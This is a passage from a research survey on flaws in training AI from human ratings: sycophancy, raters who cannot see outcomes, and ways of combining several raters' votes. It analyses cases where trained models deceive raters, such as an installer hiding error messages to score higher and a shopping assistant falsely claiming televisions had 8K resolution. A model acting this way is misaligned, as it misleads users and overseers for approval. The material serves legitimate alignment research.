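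The other test used 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When no user opinion was given, every model but the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor endorsed a sum, all the models tended to agree instead. After training, the larger models rejected the sums almost perfectly whether or not the user endorsed them, although the training data contained no mathematics. The smallest model came to agree with every false sum.

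Near-perfect scores on this test are less informative than they look, because disagreeing was always correct, so a model that had learned to disagree with everything would also get full marks. Wei and colleagues considered adding correct sums, but early trials showed that the models couldn't reliably recognize them even when no user gave an opinion. As a result, they never tested whether the trained models would agree with a user who had added correctly.

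### What the data assume about users

The recipe assumes that a user's opinion carries no information about the truth, which is an error model of users rather than raters. This is correct in the synthetic data because the program picks the opinion at random, but it is often false elsewhere. For example, a real professor of linguistics is very rarely wrong about whether "this movie is great" is positive.

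How much weight a model should give an opinion depends on how often such opinions are right. Suppose a model assigns a claim a 60% probability of being true, and a user who is right 90% of the time on such matters calls it false. If the two judgments are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 0.6/0.4 by 0.1/0.9. The probability falls to 14%, so the model should now treat the claim as probably false. If the user is right only half the time, the multiplier is 1 and the opinion should have no effect. The synthetic data train the model to treat users' opinions this way. But users are closer to the 90% case when they describe their own symptoms, their employer's rules or what they said to their sister last week.

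The filter makes the assumption stronger. It keeps only claims that the model already classifies correctly, so any user in the data who disagrees with the model is wrong. Half the users are still right, but those users all agree with the model's existing answer.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy is an excess of a useful ability to revise answers in light of new information. They tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic by adding a false claim to questions the models could answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain if the models were seeking the user's approval. If this account is right, training a model to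 ignore users may also make it ignore good evidence.

### Whether trained models contradict users who are right

Several studies since 2025 have looked for this drawback. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models on synthetic data in the style of Wei and colleagues. They then had a hesitant user suggest the correct answer to 1,000 questions that the models had answered incorrectly. For comparison, they prompted the original models to reason step by step.

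| Model | Accuracy with no suggestion | Accuracy after a wrong suggestion, before training | Accuracy after a wrong suggestion, after training | Correct suggestions accepted, after training | Correct suggestions accepted, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.9% | 6.8% | 20.1% | 35.2% | 75.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.4% | 8.1% | 23.8% | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7% | 11.5% | 21.6% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

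The trained models recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong suggestions, and they rejected most of the correct suggestions. Beigi and colleagues give no acceptance rate for the models with neither training nor special prompts. But step-by-step prompting left the models about as sycophantic as before, so the acceptance rate with that prompting is a reasonable substitute.

They got a better balance with their own method, which rewards reasoning steps that make the model more certain of the correct answer. Models trained this way accepted 65–80% of correct suggestions and resisted wrong ones better. The method did much less well when another group rebuilt it for a different model, so its advantage may depend on details of the method.

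A user can offer a model an opinion, such as "I think it's Bruch", or evidence, such as an encyclopedia entry. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four open models gave up a correct answer when a user merely pushed back, and how often the models corrected a wrong answer after reading a relevant note. They then trained the models to resist the pushback.

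The worst case was Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking data set. Training made it 32.9 percentage points less likely to give in to pressure, but also 53.7 points less likely to correct itself after reading the note. Llama's initial answers were correct for about 63% of these claims. Per 100 claims, the training would therefore preserve about 21 correct answers if users pressed it on every correct one, and prevent about 20 corrections if they supplied good evidence against every wrong one. So the training helps overall only if empty pressure is more common than real evidence.

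The same training worked much better on questions about obscure people and places, where it made the same model 41.9 points less likely to give in and about 10 points more likely to accept a correction. But Qwen3 8B, which had given in least to begin with, gave in more often on all four data sets after the training.

Ma and colleagues also tried plain imitation of the good answers, which is closer to what Wei and colleagues did. This reduced yielding in 13 settings, and they report a trade-off in 9 of them. That count overstates the problem because it includes any loss in correction, however small. In one of the nine, yielding fell by 34.4 points and correction by less than 2. Training on both skills together helped, though some trade-offs remained.

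The pattern also appears in larger models that were not fine-tuned for these experiments. In a test where half the claims were true and would have corrected a mistake, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus also adopted the claim far less often when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook (27%, compared with 98% for Sonnet). Instructions to resist the user lowered each model's adoption of claims from both users and trustworthy sources. A model that resists claims whether or not they are true would therefore do well on a sycophancy test that counts only cases where the user is wrong.

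One precaution is to include users who are right, so that the model can't succeed by always disagreeing. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes training data built from trivia questions, with a correct opinion to match each wrong one. Wei and colleagues' data already had this balance, but balance doesn't solve the problem the filter creates. To solve it, the data would need to include users who know something the model doesn't, and the prompt would need some sign that they do.

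Wrongly rejecting a user's correction matters more when the model can't find the answer another way. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), a checking procedure for GPT-5.1 blocked every wrong hint on a set of 500 mathematics problems but also rejected 12% of the valid ones. The model then worked those problems out itself, so the rejections mostly added computation. If a model rejected a user's correction about their allergies, it couldn't work out the right answer by reasoning.

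### Longer conversations and other kinds of sycophancy

Training against stated opinions may not help when the user objects later in the conversation. After training Llama 2 on synthetic opinions, Beigi and colleagues tested it with challenges like "Are you sure?" Its accuracy was 8.2%, compared with 12.4% for the model without this training and 55.6% when nobody challenged it. This is less surprising given Yao and colleagues' finding that deferring to a claim and giving in to a bare objection are different habits.

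*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that a bare objection can prompt a model to find its own mistake if the model has space to reason before it answers. Training a model to hold its position whenever a user objects could remove that benefit.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) applied Wei and colleagues' approach to a newer model, SmolLM3 3B, using 800 true-or-false questions. On 100 further questions, the share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion fell from 24% to 1%, and accuracy when an opinion was stated rose by 22 points. So the approach still works on the kind of question it trains on. Their measure counts any change as sycophancy, even one from wrong to right, so a model that ignored users' opinions entirely would get a perfect score.

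They also tested five-turn conversations, but only with a training method of their own. The method delayed the model's first change of answer by an average of 0.8 turns. They had trained the model on conversations of the same type, so this doesn't show that training on single questions carries over to conversations. In one group of conversations, about ethical stereotypes, the correct answer was always "false", which would again favor a rigid model.

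The evidence on moral and emotional sycophancy is thinner and mostly discouraging. Yao and colleagues report that earlier research on 11 models found that they protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than people did, and that they sided with whichever party was asking in 48% of moral conflicts. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad removed 1,000 of the billions of weights in two small open models, choosing those that most supported factual sycophancy. The models deferred less to false claims, including in forms that the researchers had not used to pick the weights. But the removal had no consistent effect on excessive praise for users' work or validation of their moral views. Fine-tuning might have broader effects than removing weights from a trained model. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that training on film reviews will stop a model from telling users they were right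 to treat someone badly.

### Doing without labels

Since the filtered labels always match the model's own unprompted answers, a developer might use those answers directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They asked a model each question plainly and recorded its reply. Then they added a sentence in which the user favored a wrong option, and trained the model to give the same reply. They tested the trained model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

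| Model | Avoids the user's wrong answer, before | After | Accuracy with no user opinion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

When the researchers trained Gemini on replies from the older GPT-3.5 instead of fresh answers, Gemini's accuracy on the exam fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic. Developers who reuse an old anti-sycophancy data set risk the same result.

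The method assumes that the plain answer is good and that the added sentence is irrelevant. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model could learn to ignore too much. Their own data may encourage this more than Wei and colleagues' data, because the user in their examples always favors a wrong option, so a model could usually fit them by avoiding whatever the user prefers.

Mytsyk and colleagues' method also needs no labels. The model answers the same question 64 times, each time predicting what percentage of people would answer "true", and the method rewards answers that are more common than predicted. If every prediction is 25% but 40% of the answers are "true", the reward is ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 for each "true" answer and ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 for each "false" one. The reward is also higher the closer the accompanying prediction is to the actual percentage. In theory, once the predictions are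 accurate, an answer that merely follows the user gets a lower reward on average than an honest one.

The share of changed answers fell from 23% to 4% on SmolLM3, but the method used about eighty times as much compute as the synthetic data. Three of the four other models they tried showed no clear improvement on these questions. Rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions worked nearly as well as the full method, a result their theory doesn't explain. The reward is also computed without access to the truth, so at best it brings out what the model believes.

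### Questions that have no label

Neither kind of training can therefore show a model which answer to a question of value is right, but both can teach it that certain features of the prompt shouldn't affect its answer. This is useful for some moral questions. According to Yang and colleagues, the ELEPHANT test checks for moral sycophancy partly by presenting the same conflict from each side in turn. A model that absolves whoever is asking has contradicted itself, and a developer can detect this without deciding who was in the wrong. A developer could train on such pairs in the same way, rewarding the model for reaching the same verdict whichever party tells the story.

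A model can be consistent in this way and still judge badly, for example by always siding with the landlord against the tenant. Some difference between the verdicts may also be justified, because the two accounts of a real quarrel usually contain different facts.

This approach can fail altogether on personal decisions. Suppose someone asks whether to take a better-paid job in another city and mentions that they would rather stay near their parents. Consistency training would treat this preference as an opinion to ignore and push the model toward the advice it would give someone who hadn't mentioned it. But which choice is better for this person depends largely on that preference. If the same user also says that moving would cost $500, but the quotes they pasted in total $8,000, the model should correct the figure and still take the preference into account.

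Before training starts, whoever writes the training data has to decide which of the user's views are mistakes to resist and which are values to serve. In the 17 data sets, the developer could rely on the labels, because a film review is positive or negative whatever the user thinks. Advice about a job has no such label, so the developer has to make the judgment.

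## Raters who cannot see the outcome

A rater can value the right things, reason sensibly and still approve bad work, because a rating depends on what the rater believes the AI did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters approved because it looked like a grasp on video. Training an AI to ignore users' opinions does not prevent this error, which occurs even when no one has offered an opinion.

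Researchers have tried both having the learner model what the rater believed and showing the rater more of what happened before asking for a rating. This error is therefore a good case for comparing the two kinds of fix.

### How hiding an error raises the score

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the problem formally. Let s be the full sequence of events, and o the part of it that the rater observes. G(s) is the value the rater would place on the events if they knew them, and B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to s after seeing o. The rater values what they see at

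V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where the sum runs over all possible sequences. The rater then chooses between two observations by the Bradley–Terry formula, using these values. An ordinary reward model assumes that the rater saw everything. With enough comparisons, it gives each sequence of events the value of its appearance, V(o), so training favors whatever looks best on average.

Suppose an AI installs software, and the installation works half the time. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. An honest AI reports the outcome either way, so its average score is 0.5. Another AI hides all its messages. Raters who see no error message believe success is 90% likely, so they give this AI 0.9. Both AIs succeed equally often, but the reward model scores the silent one 0.4 higher. The gap is almost the same as in the flattery example, and training would amplify it in the same way.

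The raters' guess of 90% may be reasonable, because most software does report its errors. Lang and colleagues show that if raters knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly, their ratings would be correct on average. In this example, such raters would expect a silent installation to work half the time and score it at 0.5. But training changes how the AI behaves, so a belief that was accurate during rating may be false by the end of training.

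### Looking better and proving too much

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing an AI with the best possible one. In "deceptive inflation", the AI makes raters overestimate its results more than the best AI would, and so looks better. In "overjustification", the AI makes raters underestimate its results less than the best AI would, but does worse work as a result. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

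At least one of these failures must occur whenever training picks an AI that looks better than the best one but is actually worse. The reason is that

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If apparent value goes up while true value goes down, either the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk.

One of their examples shows both failures. An AI installs the programming language Python, which is worth 1, and can then try to add the NumPy package. Half the time this succeeds and adds 5; otherwise it fails and subtracts 1. With normal logging, a failure produces an error message and a success produces nothing. The AI can also ask for a detailed log, but users dislike reading about a success at length, which subtracts 1. The values below follow from these numbers.

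| After installing Python, the AI | True value | Apparent value if raters think silence means a 10% chance that NumPy is installed | Apparent value if they think 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Adds NumPy with normal logging | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Adds NumPy with a detailed log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Normal logging is best, but neither group of raters would lead the AI to choose it. Suspicious raters teach it to produce a log that nobody wants, while trusting raters teach it to skip the job, because they already give it most of the credit when it logs nothing. Telling raters to be more skeptical would therefore only replace the skipped job with the unwanted log.

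### Correcting for what the rater believes

In the first installer example, suppose the learner is told that raters take silence to mean a 90% chance of success. From the cases where raters saw the outcome, it learns that success is worth 1 more than failure. The raters' belief is then enough to explain why silence scored 0.9, so the learner infers that they don't care about silence itself. It scores the silent runs by their actual outcomes, which average 0.5. Hiding the outcome therefore no longer raises the score, though the learner doesn't yet reward honesty.

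If the learner assumes a different figure, it attributes the difference to a liking or dislike for silence, and the score for hiding becomes 0.5 + (0.9 − the assumed belief).

| Belief the learner assumes | Value it attributes to silence itself | Score for hiding | Score for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 80% | +0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 90% (correct) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

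A designer might well choose 50%, reasoning that raters probably know how often the task succeeds, and this would bring back the original error in full. The learner also can't work out the 90% from the ratings unless it assumes that raters are indifferent to silence, because the ratings reflect only the sum of a value and an error, as with flattery. A score of 0.9 would also fit raters who believe the task succeeds 80% of the time and slightly prefer a short log.

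Knowing the correct belief is sometimes not enough. The calculation above assumed that silence is worth the same whether or not the installation worked. Without that assumption, the ratings of silent runs give the learner a single equation:

0.9 × (value of a hidden success) + 0.1 × (value of a hidden failure) = 0.9

Values of 1 and 0 satisfy it, but so do values of 0 and 9. A learner that settled on 0 and 9 would give hiding an average score of 4.5, so the AI would hide its errors even though the learner had the rater's beliefs exactly right.

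Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the rater's beliefs are known and comparisons are unlimited, the ratings determine the values up to a constant, plus any change that cancels out under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation. Adding 1 to hidden success and subtracting 9 from hidden failure is such a change. They call the set of these changes the "ambiguity", and the true values can be recovered only when zero is its only member, as in the NumPy example. Raters there can't tell a silent success from an AI that stopped, but the steps involved in stopping also occur in sequences that raters can identify, and those sequences determine the steps' value.

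Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated rater in four versions of the installation examples. A learner that ignored the rater's beliefs never found the best action, while one that used the correct beliefs found it in three of the four. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. In the fourth version, the AI still hid errors. They also constructed a case where a learner that uses the true beliefs can infer values that fit the ratings but lead to worse behavior than ignoring beliefs altogether.

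A more encouraging theorem shows that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportionally small error in the inferred values. But whether there is ambiguity depends on the rater's actual beliefs, which the designer is unsure about.

The correction also requires the learner to have access to a full record that the rater lacked, because the learner scored the silent runs by what happened in them. A developer can log every command an AI runs on a computer, but it would be much harder to record everything relevant that happens after an AI gives someone medical advice.

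### When nobody can write the beliefs down

Lang and Forré describe a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. They do this because someone who skims a long log does not assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Each feature has a true strength and a strength the rater believes it has. The rating is the sum of the believed strengths, each weighted by how much the rater likes or dislikes that feature.

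This makes it possible to learn from raters who miss things. In one of their examples, a rater overlooks a vulnerability in an otherwise valid block of code. If the rater never notices a vulnerability in any block, the ratings contain no information about how much vulnerabilities matter, and the learner might even infer that they are good. Now suppose the rater does notice a vulnerability in another valid block and, for illustration, rates that block −2 and the first block +1. Given what the rater noticed, a learner can calculate that validity is worth 1 and a vulnerability −3, then correct the first block's rating from +1 to −2.

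In general, the true values can be recovered if the features of anything the AI might do are a weighted sum of the features that raters believed they saw. In practice, this means raters must recognize each kind of problem at least some of the time.

The learner still needs information about what the rater noticed, and nobody has a list of the features a rater uses. Lang and Forré address this with "belief model covering". A designer's model covers the rater's, even if it uses different features, when it can reproduce both the true worth of every sequence of events and the ratings the rater would give, for any values the rater might hold. If the designer's model covers the rater's and leaves no ambiguity, any values in it that fit the ratings will give the correct worth of everything the AI does.

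A more flexible model is more likely to cover the rater's own model, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity. In a toy example with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, a flexible model could not recover the values. It could once Lang and Forré assumed that scenes have the same value if they are rotations or mirror images of each other. This is reasonable for a button, but it is again a normative assumption that did not come from the ratings.

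One proposal is to take the features from the internal activity of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots. The developer adapts a copy of the model to match the rater's understanding, gives it only what the rater saw, and finds a weighted sum of the copy's internal activity that predicts the ratings. The developer then gives the original model the full record and applies the same weights to its activity to estimate the true value.

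For this to work, a concept like "contains a vulnerability" has to correspond to a consistent direction in the model's activity. There is some evidence for this from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activity down into directions people can interpret. The harder part is getting a copy that misses what the rater misses. If the copy notices a vulnerability that the rater overlooked, the learner will take the good rating as a sign that the rater doesn't mind vulnerabilities. Lang and Forré propose three ways to produce the copy:

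- When the relevant information is simply absent from what the rater saw, use the same model without adapting it. This is ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model learns from the rater's view and not from the full record.
- Prompt or fine-tune the model to think like a typical human evaluator. They point out that this might change what the model writes without changing its internal activity.
- Use an earlier version of the model from partway through training, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as the rater.

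Even the simplest of these relies on a guess about the rater. In the installer example, a model that reads a silent log has no more information than the rater, but it might estimate a 60% chance of success where the rater estimates 90%. Lang and Forré present the proposal as preliminary and did not test it.

### What raters think the AI can do

Raters also have beliefs about what the AI can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car is slightly clumsy, training it on that preference could send it off the cliff.

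To test whether such beliefs affect ratings, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving safely and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. The analysis included 46 people from each group and only the answers they were extremely confident about.

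People who saw the crash favored cautious driving more than people who saw the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would favor more cautious driving about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the study shows that beliefs can shift ratings, but it doesn't show how wrong raters' beliefs normally are. The crash video might also have made people more cautious about driving in general, though their written answers right after the videos suggest that it did lower their opinion of this car.

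Dandekar and colleagues used a simulation to measure how raters' mistaken beliefs about an agent affect its performance. The agent crossed a grid with cliffs, making a certain share of its moves at random, and simulated raters chose between its paths based on what they thought that share was. When the agent made no random moves, its average return was 7.92 with raters who knew this and 3.47 with raters who thought half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, its average return was −7.36 with accurate raters and −8.45 with raters who thought none were, because it learned from the latter to walk too close to the cliffs. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness. At the fourth, where 10% of moves were random, raters who thought none were did better than accurate ones (3.11 compared with 1.47).

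They advise repairing the ratings by showing raters representative, unfiltered examples of what the AI currently does, and updating the examples as training proceeds. In the installer example, raters who had seen a fair sample of silent runs and their outcomes would lower their 90% toward 50%. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) combines the two kinds of fix more directly, using interfaces designed to lead raters to choose as the learner's model assumes. Whoever selects the examples shown to raters could also mislead them. Dandekar and colleagues warn that leaving out the AI's failures would be manipulation.

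### Showing raters the consequences

Developers could also delay the rating until the rater knows the outcome. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad ones may be unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead simulate the consequences in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

Their main test used a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see a table of three products, with the price and eight features of each, but the customer has to ask it about them. The customer's true utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy something that lacks the feature. If they buy a suitable product, their utility is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price they paid.

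A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and the rater, and also simulated what happened after the purchase. It compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. In one version, it rated each conversation as soon as the customer had decided what to do. In the other, it rated the conversation after the simulation showed whether the product met the customer's need.

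When trained on immediate ratings, the smaller model, Llama 2 7B, learned to please customers while misleading them. Its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. At least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable. When the model was trained with hindsight, its average rating was only 0.41, but average utility rose to +0.18. In an example from a similar pair of models, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The model trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two of them did, while the model trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

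Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with assistants based on Llama 3 8B.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings given in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

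Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally. A developer with only those ratings could not have told which assistant was misleading its customers. AI critiques help raters find flaws they could in principle see, so they would be of limited use to a rater without access to the product table.

The study is good evidence that the method produced a better assistant, but weaker evidence about human raters, because an AI gave all the ratings used in training. People did change their ratings sharply when they learned what they had bought, but they learned the actual outcome. This doesn't show whether they would respond as sensibly to a simulated one.

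### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a flawed simulator still gives the AI no reason to deceive, as long as the simulator's errors don't depend on what the AI tells the user. In the installer example, suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that installations work 70% of the time, whatever the AI reports. Raters who see its predictions will give the honest AI and the silent AI the same average score, 0.7. That score is too high, but the AI can't raise it by hiding an error.

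This depends on keeping the AI's own claims away from the simulator. If the simulator treats "installation complete" as true, the AI can again raise its score with false claims. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

An independent simulator can still teach the AI to do the wrong thing, because the simulator's mistakes can become systematic errors in the ratings. Suppose one way of installing the software works 50% of the time and another works 40%, but the simulator estimates 45% for the first and 60% for the second. Training will favor the second method, and the AI will recommend it without any intent to deceive.

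Their theorem does not cover this case, because it deals only with consequences that arrive after the simulation stops and assumes that the steps the rater does see are accurate. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, and the reward at any step can vary by at most 1, stopping after 20 steps could distort a comparison by up to 1.09, and stopping after 50 steps by up to 0.05.

Liang and colleagues tested a less accurate simulator by simulating outcomes with Llama 2 7B instead of a model ten times its size. Utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. This suggests the simulator need not be very accurate, at least when the outcome is as simple as whether a television has a feature listed in a table. A harder test would be a simulator with a consistent bias, such as one that always predicts that customers will be happy with the most expensive television.

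This repair uses a model of the world instead of the model of the rater's mind that the belief correction needs. That is a clear improvement for shopping and software, because a developer can check a simulator by looking up the television's resolution or running the program, but has no comparable way to check what a rater was thinking. The advantage shrinks when the outcome depends on the person. If the advice is about a job in another city, the simulator has to predict whether the user will take the job and whether they will be glad they did. The second prediction requires a model of what the user values, which is what the ratings were supposed to provide.

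## Several raters for one answer: votes and rater models

A developer who can't show raters the outcome can still ask several people to rate the same answer and combine their choices. Each rater is as fallible as before, so combining their choices helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose five raters are each right 75% of the time and err independently, meaning that one rater's mistake about an answer doesn't make another's more likely. Their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each of them right only 40% of the time, as in the flattery example, the majority is right about 32% of the time. With 101 such raters, it is right about 2% of the time.

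In practice, voting tends to improve accuracy less than this calculation suggests. In one study, described in the next section, majority voting raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%, whereas a vote among even three independent raters would have reached 84%. One likely reason is that some questions are harder than others. In every row below, the raters are right 75% of the time on average.

| How often each rater is right | One rater | Majority of five | Majority of a very large group |
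|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every question | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| 95% on half the questions, 55% on the rest | 75% | 80% | 100% |
| 95% on 60% of the questions, 45% on the rest | 75% | 76% | 60% |

In the bottom row, a single rater gets a hard question right almost half the time, but a large crowd almost never does.

The same feature of an answer can also mislead several raters. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question will both be wrong 4% of the time if their errors are independent. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) recall a project on finding names in text where people tended to miss the same hard names, and so agreed on more mistakes than independent raters would have.

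Correlation of this kind reduces the effective number of raters. If the judgments of any two raters have correlation ρ, a group of n raters is about as precise as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent raters, so five raters with a correlation of 0.3 are about as precise as 2.3 independent ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this to 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 under shared conditions. With a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, they are about as precise as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation among people who rate AI outputs. The formula also accounts only for the loss of precision, not for a bias that all the raters share.

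### Estimating how each rater errs

A majority vote counts everyone equally, although some raters are better than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Its data came from anaesthetists who used a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyzes the same data.

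The method assumes that each item has one true category. Each rater has a table of error rates, which gives the chance of each label for each true category. A rater might catch most harmful answers, for example, but also flag many harmless ones. If we knew the true categories, we could count each rater's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could work out the likely categories. Dawid and Skene alternate between the two:

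1. Start from the votes. If two of three raters call an answer harmful, treat it as 67% likely to be harmful.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these probabilities to estimate the rater's error rates. Estimate how common each category is in the same way.
3. Use Bayes' rule and the error rates to recalculate the probabilities for every answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

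Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which step 3 overrules the majority. To put it in terms of harmful answers, suppose 20% of all answers are harmful and the estimated error rates are as follows.

| Rater | Flags a harmful answer | Flags a harmless answer | This rater's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| Ben | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| Cara | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

The probability that the answer is harmful and gets these three votes is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and the probability that it is harmless and gets them is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The answer is therefore only 11% likely to be harmful, even though two of the three raters called it harmful. The probability is this low because harmful answers are uncommon, Ann and Ben often flag harmless answers as harmful, and Cara seldom misses a harmful one.

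When each rater is equally accurate on both categories, the calculation reduces to a weighted vote in which a rater who is right with probability p gets the weight ln[p/(1 − p)]. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first outweighs five of the second. A rater who answers at random gets zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their votes count as evidence for the opposite answer. By contrast, the judge-based β of Horter and colleagues could at most discard a bad rating.

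Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to the meanings of 45 English words in context, with up to 25 crowdworkers labeling each sentence. The method gave a confident label for most sentences, including many for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The crowdsourced labels cost less than half as much as conventional ones. The method suits this task well because a dictionary lists the possible meanings in advance and most sentences clearly fit one of them.

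### Two explanations for the same votes

The estimates come entirely from how often raters agree, which leaves the method open to two serious errors. They are easiest to see with three raters, two equally common categories, and raters who are equally accurate on both. Write q = 2p − 1 for a rater's skill, so that q is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If raters 1 and 2 err independently, then

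2 × (how often 1 and 2 agree) − 1 = q₁ × q₂

Three raters give three such equations, one for each pair. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, raters 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and raters 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so q₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and q₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. Both values fit the ratings perfectly. The raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time if q₁ is 0.8, or 10%, 20% and 30% of the time if it is −0.8, which reverses every inferred answer.

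To choose between them, analysts assume that raters are mostly competent. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lists the usual versions of this assumption: every rater is right at least half the time, raters are right at least half the time on average, or one particular rater is. Pullin and colleagues' software uses a weak prior that each rater is right 60% of the time. Starting the alternation from the votes also favours the solution in which raters are mostly right. These assumptions are reasonable for anaesthetists, but in the flattery example, where each rater is right 40% of the time, they select the mirror image. The method would report that each rater is right 60% of the time and mark the flattering answers as correct.

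Assuming independence causes a different error. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls independence the method's key assumption, a simplification but a very useful one in practice. Suppose Dan and Eve share a bias. Each is right 70% of the time, but they agree 90% of the time. Fay, who doesn't share the bias, is right 90% of the time and agrees with each of them 66% of the time. Solving the same equations gives these estimates.

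| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | 70% | 95% |
| Eve | 70% | 95% |
| Fay | 90% | 68% |

Because the method treats the agreement between Dan and Eve as proof of skill, it ranks Fay, the best rater, as the worst. Dan and Eve now each get almost four times her weight. In a master's thesis on medical tests, Torrance (1994) found the same pattern. When some observers made dependent errors, the method usually underestimated their error rates and overestimated those of any independent observers in the group.

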